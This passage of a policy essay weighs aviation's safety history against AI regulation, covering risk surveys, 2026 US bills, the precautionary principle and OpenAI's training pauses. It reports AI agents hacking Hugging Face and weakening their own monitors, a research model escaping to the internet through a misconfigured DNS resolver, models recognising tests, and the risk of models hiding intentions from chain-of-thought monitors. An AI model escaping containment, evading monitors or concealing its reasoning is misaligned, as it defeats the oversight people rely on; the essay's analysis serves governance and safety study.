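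Aeroplanes sometimes kill people on the ground, but AI may put a much larger share of its risk on people who never agreed to it. The people who run Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments, and customers who stop using a company's chatbot are still exposed to its agents. In the worst case that researchers describe, the harm would reach people who had never used AI. Building first may still be worthwhile, but its defenders have to explain why developers may put other people at risk without their consent. The history of aviation doesn't help them much, because its risks fell mostly on people who chose to fly.

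### One failure, found and fixed

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which allows a small test of the replies. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people had asked of them. He said they should have been in sandboxes (closed testing environments), but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, which is roughly what the NTSB does after a crash.

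In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

This supports LeCun because the failure came early and was small enough to survive, and because the company corrected its methods before going on. Engineers could pause the September model, change the set-up and start again.

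The July hack did not prevent the September failure, though. The two may have had different causes, but the sequence is a little like that of the Comets. After one broke up near Elba, the Comets went back into service with dozens of changes, and another broke up two weeks later.

The case gives less support to the idea that theory without working systems is usually wrong. Researchers had warned for years that a capable AI might get out of a closed environment, and cutting the internet connection is one of the most obvious precautions. Even LeCun, the leading defender of learning by experience, calls the recent incidents "totally preventable". If he is right, OpenAI needed a failure to make it act, not to discover the danger, as American politicians did with mid-air collisions before 1956. That is an argument for taking known precautions in advance.

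As part of the new arrangement, OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, a practice with no equivalent in aviation. This is probably sensible, since the models are good at finding weaknesses, but it works only if they report the ones they find.

### How good is the comparison?

The analogy between AI and the aeroplane is strong if AI shares the features that let airlines learn from crashes. Wings were not one of those features, so it doesn't matter that AI has none. Both technologies had frightened critics and confident inventors, but this similarity doesn't support the analogy, because neither the fear nor the confidence made flying safer.

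The same standard applies to the comparisons that people worried about AI prefer. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Bengio wants guardrails for AI like those for nuclear arms. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is much easier to copy and hide. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who likened the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level isn't ready for a weapon, but the same process can enrich it further. Physicists know exactly how enrichment continues, whereas nobody knows how AI will develop from its current level.

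For aircraft, the features that matter are the ones that let people learn from failure at a bearable cost.

| What made learning from failure work | Aircraft | AI | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials taught what theory could not | The Wrights had to replace the published tables | Developers often discover a model's behaviour by running it | Strong |
| People survived to correct the fault | Crashes killed some of those exposed | True of every failure so far, but perhaps not of a far more capable system | Strong now, weak for the feared case |
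| Failures were easy to notice | Wreckage is hard to miss | Australia's government learned in September of a breach in June | Partial |
| Tests predicted behaviour in use | Usually, though not for the Comet | Less reliable if a model recognises the test | Weak |
| Engineers had time between designs | Often years | Often months | Partial |
| Owners could withdraw a faulty type | Regulators could ground all of them | A company can pause its own models, but not copies that others have downloaded | Partial |
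| Those at risk could refuse | Pilots went on strike and passengers stayed away | Outsiders may have no choice | Weak |

The comparison is therefore fairly good for a program that reads X-rays in a hospital, where a mistake harms a limited number of patients and doctors can check the results and switch the program off. It becomes less useful as systems become more capable and act more on their own. People most often make the build-first argument in response to worries about these more capable and independent systems, for which the comparison with the aeroplane is poor.

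## Aviation as an argument for early rules on AI

People who want governments to regulate AI soon also cite the history of aviation. They argue that flying is safe because regulators check aircraft before they carry passengers, independent investigators study crashes, and pilots report mistakes that nearly caused crashes. They want similar institutions for AI.

The history of American aviation supports early rules on AI better than it supports building first and regulating later, because federal rules came early. But the differences between AI and aircraft matter for this argument too. For instance, a certificate based on tests is less reliable if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Such differences are reasons not to wait for accidents, but they also make aviation's institutions harder to copy.

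### Would you board this plane?

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They wrote that technology companies were racing to put "all of humanity on that plane". Raskin also made the comparison in an interview with the television presenter Lester Holt, who replied "Leave me at the gate!", according to *Video Link*, a forum post about the interview.

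The engineers in the comparison stand for AI researchers who answered a survey in summer 2022. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine learning conferences the year before. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. The essay described these people as researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts chose them for their conference papers, regardless of employer.

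The claim about half of them is roughly right, but the figure depends on the question. One question asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

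AI Impacts also asked smaller random groups about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the essay's wording. The median estimate was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general, and 10% when it was about humans failing to control AI. Only 162 people answered the second version, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so the essay's "half", read strictly, is about 81 people.

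The median probability for extinction through loss of control of AI is also higher than the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the two groups may have differed by chance, or that people found the more specific story easier to believe.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and a 15% response rate. Half or nearly half of respondents still gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on two of the four questions.

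| What the question asked about | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similar | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causing extinction or similar within 100 years | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

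Most of the people contacted did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives two reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5% median, but it doesn't show how many of the people who didn't reply would have said 10%.

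Other surveys have produced lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of similar researchers in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 forecasting study, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Few passengers would board a plane with even a 0.38% chance of crashing, which is one crash in about 260 flights.

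### Is a forecast like an engineer's estimate?

In the 1990s, a 1,000-mile flight on a US airline had roughly a 1 in 1.7 million chance of a fatal accident. Engineers can estimate the risk of a particular aircraft from accident records and tests of its parts, but there are no records of earlier superintelligences. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made this criticism soon after the essay appeared, calling the comparison "wildly misleading" because flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers".

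The survey's results support part of his criticism. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the 69-year gap is a reason to doubt the forecasts. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, complained that it never specified how AI would cause extinction.

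The researchers were not telling anyone to stay at the gate, either. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from such machines likelier than bad ones. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current pace and 39% chose faster. Engineers who expected a crash wouldn't ask for an earlier departure. The boarding question leaves out whatever is at the destination, and someone flying to a hospital for a life-saving operation might accept a risk that a tourist would refuse. (About 70% did want society to give safety research a higher priority.)

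Giansiracusa also objected that AI experts gain from making AI seem powerful, whereas airlines gain nothing from telling passengers that flying is risky. This is a fair reason to be careful with a chief executive's estimate, but a weaker reason to dismiss a survey that reports researchers' answers only in aggregate.

But the passenger's position is no better if the numbers are guesses. No aviation authority would certify an aircraft whose engineers admitted that they had no way to calculate the risk and that their guesses ranged from below 1% to above 10%. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, defends the forecasts similarly in the FAQ. She says they are rough estimates but refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that governments have to act on somebody's guess in any case. The boarding comparison is therefore a reasonable argument for finding out more before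 takeoff, though it doesn't establish whether the risk is 10%.

The aviation comparison has also become more apt since 2023. The original survey was about machines that its respondents thought were decades away, though the essay applied it to GPT-4 and its successors. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, a company building the technology, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is still a judgement that isn't based on accident records, and Axios points out that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for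 enormous uncertainty.

### Certification before use

Few American proposals for AI go as far as the type certificate that an airliner's design needs. The closest came in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, when six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. The FRONTIER Act combines audits with transparency reports. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as part of a broader AI bill made to stand alone.

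ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would create a federal department for AI, pause the development of advanced systems and ban superintelligence. The department could run a certification scheme. The ban goes further than the Air Commerce Act, which didn't ban more powerful kinds of aeroplane.

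To certify a model, a regulator would need to know what counts as failing. A jet engine passes the fan-blade test if its casing holds the broken blade. For AI, one of the more specific attempts to define failure is in the AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, which would let federal authorities halt a model. Another report from the Office of Rep. Lieu lists the bill's triggers, which include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, and a model trying to hide its abilities or evade shutdown.

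Deaths and damage can be measured only after the harm has happened, so they can justify withdrawing a model but can't be used to approve one. A test could reveal in advance whether a model evades shutdown, but people would have to agree on what counts as evasion. For example, an agent that finishes its current step after being ordered to stop might be evading the order, or it might have misread it.

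Certification also requires a stable design. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months and change the software around them even more often. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software than in the standard set-up. A regulator who had certified the model in the standard set-up would have approved something much less capable than the system people could build with it. Certifying every change would be slow, but if no changes were certified, the original certificate would be meaningless within weeks. Aviation regulators require fresh approval only for large changes to a design. Engineers can usually tell which changes to a wing are large, but this is harder to judge for an AI system.

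### An investigator for AI accidents

In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The nearest model in aviation is the National Transportation Safety Board.

Just as air crash investigators need wreckage, a board for AI would need records of what the system did and of its instructions, and access to the model itself. METR examined the Hugging Face hack, but a private organisation has no legal power to demand a company's records. A public board could have that power, with rules to keep trade secrets and dangerous details out of its published reports. It would also need protection for witnesses, like the rule that keeps the Safety Board's official reports out of lawsuits. Without it, a company's lawyers would advise its engineers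 to say as little as possible.

Unlike Lahm, who couldn't rerun the propeller failure at Fort Myer, AI investigators could put a copy of the model back in the same situation hundreds of times and see how often it does the same thing. But repeating a failure doesn't explain it. OpenAI knew that its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them and still had no satisfying explanation. The engineers who tested the Comet in a water tank could find the crack, and metallurgists already understood metal fatigue. Researchers don't yet have comparable knowledge of why a model takes one action rather than another, so an AI board might often publish a precise account of what happened but only a weak explanation.

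Accident investigators might also lack independence. The Commerce Department investigated crashes in the 1930s despite its conflict of interest over the radio beacons, and one of the July 2026 bills would have the same department accredit AI auditors. If it also investigated AI accidents, it might have to decide whether an auditor it had approved had missed the fault, a conflict that a separate board would avoid.

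### Reporting the near misses

An AI near miss might be an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails because a password has expired. Nobody outside the company would hear of it, though a competitor may be about to run the same test where the password is still valid.

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary national hub where laboratories could report AI failures, security breaches and other hazardous incidents to the federal government. They asked where a whistleblower would go now. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, which works on AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that a central database would let companies see several similar incidents together and look for the root cause. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* also cites a database at the OECD, an organisation of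 mostly rich countries, in which incidents rose by almost half between April and October. More people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it, so the rise doesn't show that AI systems had become less reliable.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office. Compulsory reporting would capture incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet, but it differs from NASA's confidential scheme for pilots.

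Removing names from reports, as NASA does, would protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. There are many thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI models, so a report detailed enough to be useful would often identify the company. The hub could still protect individual employees, and it could share the lesson while withholding the details, but companies would have to trust it with information their competitors would like to have.

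Aviation also has a simple measure of a near miss, because distance is easy to record. AI companies have no agreed measure of how close an agent came to doing serious harm. Until they have one, one company may report every blocked attempt to reach the internet while another reports none, and the company that reports more carefully will look more dangerous.

### What American states require

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), which summarises both laws, puts the maximum fine for a first violation of the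 New York law at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it covers. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

These laws require publication, reports and audits, but not a certificate before release. Their reporting rules are closer to the law on accidents than to NASA's scheme, because developers report to avoid a fine, whereas pilots report to NASA partly to gain protection from one. Annual audits are also slow for AI, since a company could release and replace a model between audits.

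Fast reports can still be valuable, as the delay over the Australian Medicare breach showed. But a report to New York's officials wouldn't necessarily have reached Australian officials, and a reporting deadline doesn't help until the developer has noticed the incident.

Congress may override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. If a similar law passed early in 2027 and covered audits, Illinois could lose its first two rounds of audits. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

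Aeroplanes cross state borders, so the 1926 Act put flights between states under one authority. AI models cross those borders more easily. That is a good reason to have federal rules, whatever one thinks of this draft, but a poor reason to remove state rules before federal ones exist.

### Could early rules do harm?

Critics of early regulation worry that it will lock in a bad design. If regulators write standards around today's language models, a developer with a safer but unfamiliar design might have to meet requirements that make no sense for it. LeCun expects a quite different design to succeed. Aviation offers some reassurance, because the government was licensing airliners with wooden wings in 1931, but airlines still moved to metal after one of those wings broke. Regulators can also write a rule about results, such as requiring an engine to contain a broken blade, and let engineers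 choose the method. This is harder for AI, because rules about results need agreed measures of failure, which do not exist yet.

Rules can also protect large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than their smaller rivals. Aviation companies had commercial reasons to lobby for the 1926 Act, but that didn't make the Act a mistake, because barnstormers were causing most of the fatal accidents. In AI, though, the best-known incidents have come from one of the largest developers. New York's revenue threshold therefore applies the rules to roughly the right companies and spares start-ups, but it would miss a small company that downloaded a powerful model and used it recklessly.

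The third objection, and the most serious for anyone who wants to copy aviation, is that its rulebook took decades to write and many of its rules were written in response to fatal accidents. A new AI agency could copy the forms and job titles in a year, but it would have no comparable list of the ways AI fails, so its certificates might reassure people more than they should.

This objection is much stronger against certification than against independent investigation or confidential reporting. A regulator has to know what to test for before it can certify anything, and investigations and reports help it find out. American aviation had licences about half a century before it had a fully independent investigator or confidential reporting. Governments could reverse that order for AI, starting with reports and investigations and using what they learn to write the first standards.

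## Acting before harm or learning from it

People who make rules for a new technology have to start before they know how dangerous it is, and there were two views about how to do this before the dispute about AI. Some think rule-makers should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. The pause in AI development that many Americans told pollsters they wanted is a version of this view. Others would let people try the technology and correct its faults as they appear, as in the build-first argument.

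### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage.

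This is the weak form of the principle. It removes one excuse for delay but doesn't oblige anyone to act. A minister who thinks a measure costs too much, or that the threat isn't serious, can refuse it without breaking the rule. Few people object to the weak form, since hardly anyone believes a town should wait until it is certain about the next flood before repairing its flood wall.

The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a technology is safe before using it. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, comes close to this with its rule that activities should not go ahead where people don't fully understand their possible harmful effects.

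For AI, the two forms lead to very different laws. Under the weak form, a government could require safety tests in response to a plausible but unproven warning. Under the strong form, a company could not release a model until it had shown that the model was safe, and nobody knows how to show that for the most capable models. Campaigners sometimes defend the weak form but then ask for a ban that only the strong form would justify. Their critics sometimes refute the strong form and conclude that governments can wait, even though the weak form could still justify acting now.

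### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that requiring proof of safety for every choice forbids all of them, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Approving a new drug may poison some patients, and refusing it may let others die of the disease. Similarly, banning a medical AI system would prevent its mistakes but also the diagnoses that only it would have made.

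Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice the risks that come to mind easily and neglect the others. Films could matter even if they don't make anyone more afraid overall. Someone who can picture a robot army, but not the patients a delay would harm, may give the army more weight. But a cure for cancer is easier to imagine than an AI system with a badly chosen goal, so vividness can favour the optimists too.

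The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting where it applies. His rule is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who followed that rule everywhere would never cross a road. Gardiner, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, therefore kept it for cases that meet these conditions:

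- People have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.
- The threats they are comparing are realistic.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that scholars who otherwise disagree about the principle all accept that it should apply only to realistic threats. Without that condition, anyone could use it to block a technology by inventing a catastrophe, and anyone else could use it to oppose the block by inventing a catastrophe that the block would cause.

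Gardiner's version has critics too. *There is no core to precaution* uses examples from navigation to argue that no single decision rule can capture what careful people do. That may be right, but Gardiner's conditions are still useful for checking whether a decision should be based on the worst case.

AI easily meets the condition that reliable probabilities are lacking, since even Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, calls their forecasts rough estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such estimates. Gardiner, by contrast, treats the lack of good numbers as part of the case for caution.

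Extinction is an outcome that people can't accept, and the main dispute is whether it is realistic. After the summer of 2026, it is hard to call an AI system escaping its makers' controls a fantasy, though such an escape falls far short of extinction.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A patient with a fatal disease cares a great deal about what faster progress might bring. A pause only delays most of the benefits, but people who die during it lose them entirely. Gardiner's rule therefore gives some support to a short pause in work on the most capable systems, but almost none to keeping a translation program off the market.

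### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people can't know in advance which dangers are real and have to find out by trying things. He mocked the demand for proof of safety beforehand as "trial without error". He also argued that the same technology often brings both danger and protection, so a society that blocks it to avoid the danger loses the protection too. He thought richer societies cope better with almost any disaster, and that spending money on dangers that never arrive leaves less for dealing with real ones.

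Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing predicted dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear. He preferred resilience when dangers are hard to predict. His argument is strong for new medicines or machine tools, where many people can make small mistakes and others can learn from them, but much weaker when one mistake could affect everyone.

The timing of control is a problem for both views. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but can't foresee its harms. Later they can see the harms, but by then industries and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

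Leaded petrol shows how slow learning from harm can be. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. By the time governments began to remove the lead in the 1970s, refineries and engines had been built around it for half a century. But doctors had warned about lead in exhaust fumes in the 1920s and lost the argument, so the harm was less of a surprise than the dilemma suggests.

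Collingridge advised limiting the harm from mistakes and keeping decisions easy to reverse. By that standard, an office that uses AI to draft letters but keeps staff who can write them is in a better position than one that has dismissed those staff.

### A thousand trials

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much whether people can survive a failure. Suppose developers run a series of trials with new AI systems, and the first has a 10% chance of a serious failure. The developers learn as they go, so the chance on trial k is 10% divided by k, or 5% on the second trial, 1% on the tenth and 0.01% on the thousandth. This example favors trial and error, because the risk never rises even if the systems become more powerful.

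Adding up the risks gives the expected number of failures in 1,000 trials:

0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.75

If the trials are independent, multiplying the chances of success gives the probability of no failure at all:

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × (1 − 0.1/3) × … × (1 − 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.47

If people can survive a failure, this risk is worth taking. Suppose one failure does as much harm as a hundred successful trials do good. The expected harm over the whole series then equals the benefit of 75 successful trials, which leaves the developers with an expected net benefit equal to that of more than 900.

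If the first failure ends everything, the same numbers mean a 53% chance of losing everything before the series is over, with no later successes to make up for it. The average of 0.75 failures is also no longer a useful description, because a second failure can't happen.

| Trials | Expected failures, if survivable | Chance of no failure | Chance of no failure if the risk stays at 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
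| 1 | 0.10 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 74% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 59% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 47% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 37% | practically zero |

About half of the danger in the first 1,000 trials comes in the first ten, when the developers know least, so precautions help most at the start. Although each trial is safer than the one before, the chance of having had no failure keeps falling as the trials continue. To have a good chance of never failing, the developers would need to cut the risk faster. If the risk on trial k were 10% divided by k squared, they would have about an 84% chance of never failing.

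The last column is for developers who learn only from failures. Their risk stays at 10% per trial until something goes wrong, and if that failure is final, they can't use what they learned. They would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 44 trials. Where a failure could be final, developers have to learn from something else, such as theory, smaller systems or near misses, as the Wrights learned from kites before they risked their lives in a glider.

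### What makes a failure useful

People can learn from a failure and make the next trial safer only if they notice the failure and enough people and resources survive it for another attempt. They must also be able to withdraw whatever caused it and stop the harm, or each failure will add to the damage from earlier ones. They have to do all this faster than the harm grows.

A fast response matters more than it may seem, because software can copy itself. If the damage from a runaway program doubles every ten minutes and its operators take an hour to stop it, the damage will double six times and become 64 times as large. If they take three hours, it will become more than 260,000 times as large. Cutting the response time from an hour to half an hour would reduce the final damage by seven eighths.

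A failure can meet some of these conditions and people can still learn from it too late. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants around 1930 because they were far less poisonous than the gases they replaced. The harm to the ozone layer was bounded and slow, but nobody could see it, and CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. Scientists first warned of the danger in 1974 and did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985.

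### Releasing AI in steps

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to users and correcting faults as they appear. It applies Wildavsky's trial and error to software, and OpenAI has been its best-known advocate. In 2019 the company released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, so it could watch for misuse. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the best approach was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

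For products that run on a company's own computers, iterative deployment meets the conditions fairly well. Millions of users notice faults that testers miss, most of the faults do limited harm, and the company can withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since February. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still left other safeguards to catch about one request in twelve.

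But iterative deployment begins only when a company releases something. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the July hack of Hugging Face happened during an internal test for which the company had reduced safeguards to measure everything its models could do. A slower public release would not have prevented it. As models become better at acting on their own, more of the danger comes before release.

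### Rules that depend on what a model can do

Many AI companies also have policies under which they test their models for dangerous abilities and commit to stronger protections once a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR itself in 2023, the year a company first tried such a policy, and counts twelve examples.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High capability in a dangerous area, the company may not deploy it until the risk has been sufficiently reduced. If a model reaches Critical capability, the company must have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems,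 or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stricter controls on Astra because it could not "rule out" that the model was Critical. This was precaution in the weak sense, since the company acted on a serious possibility before it had proof. Further tests confirmed by 1 September that the model was Critical. In one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software and used them in an attack.

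A threshold partly answers Sunstein's objection, because it restricts only the models that reach it. Its weakness is that developers usually measure an ability after they have created it. When OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was Critical, it already had the model and had to improve security around it. Tests can also miss abilities that testers don't know how to bring out, so a company needs to set its threshold some way below the point of danger.

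The company also decides whether it has kept its own rules. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. By August the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Companies should revise their rules as they learn, but that freedom also lets them raise a threshold just as a profitable model is about to cross it.

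### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success, on the newest models it meant to release. The company gave two reasons: the Hugging Face hack and the early evidence about Astra. The pause was therefore both a correction after a failure and a precaution against a harm that had not yet happened.

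Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory holding back a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The second pause followed the September incident in which a research model found a badly configured DNS resolver, the part of a network that looks up internet addresses, and got onto the internet.

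The changes OpenAI made show how hard it is to correct a failure faster than the harm spreads. Under the August rules, the company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to stop the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A capable hacking program can do a great deal in an hour, even though that is quick for a group decision. The monitoring also took a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the work it monitored.

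TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a mechanism for stopping the model failed in September. OpenAI had changed the design by November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), describes a system that automatically suspends a task when monitors detect a breach. The computers that run the model enforce the stop, so it no longer depends on each research team building its own off switch. Frontier research models also stop producing output if the central control system breaks down, which is sensible because a failure of the safety system then doesn't leave the models running without it.

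Failures could become harder to notice. OpenAI's monitors read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this text does not always reflect a model's goals accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions there. The monitors would be least reliable for a model that had learned to do this, which is also the kind of model people most need them to catch.

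The pauses show that a company can stop and restart frontier training without ruining itself, which some people had doubted. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, which work to stop and when the repairs were good enough. A company can fix a network in two weeks, but it would need far longer to work out how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require such a pause, and both companies carried on developing new models. Chris Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules could make rivals stop at the same point, which would reduce the commercial pressure to keep going.

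### Arguing that a model is safe enough

During the second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter practice in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

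A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong precautionary principle does, but the standard is lower. The developer has to show only that a model is "acceptably safe", which allows some risk, and only "in a given context". A developer can therefore argue that a model is safe in a sealed laboratory without showing that it is safe everywhere. This avoids much of Sunstein's objection, since developers can meet the standard for some uses and not for others.

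A safety case that lists its assumptions helps people learn from a small failure as well as guard against a large one. For example, a safety case for training a model might begin with the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The developer would support this claim with tests of each barrier and list what the tests assume, such as correct network settings. After an escape like the one in September, engineers could see which assumption was false and check every other project that relied on it.

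OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. A safety case can look complete even when it omits a danger. Until someone outside the company has the power to reject a safety case, people may also write it to suit a decision they have already made.

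### Preparing to recover

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they think the focus on models neglects the organisations that may be attacked. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever the leading companies do, so hospitals, banks and power companies will need to withstand attacks from models that nobody is monitoring.

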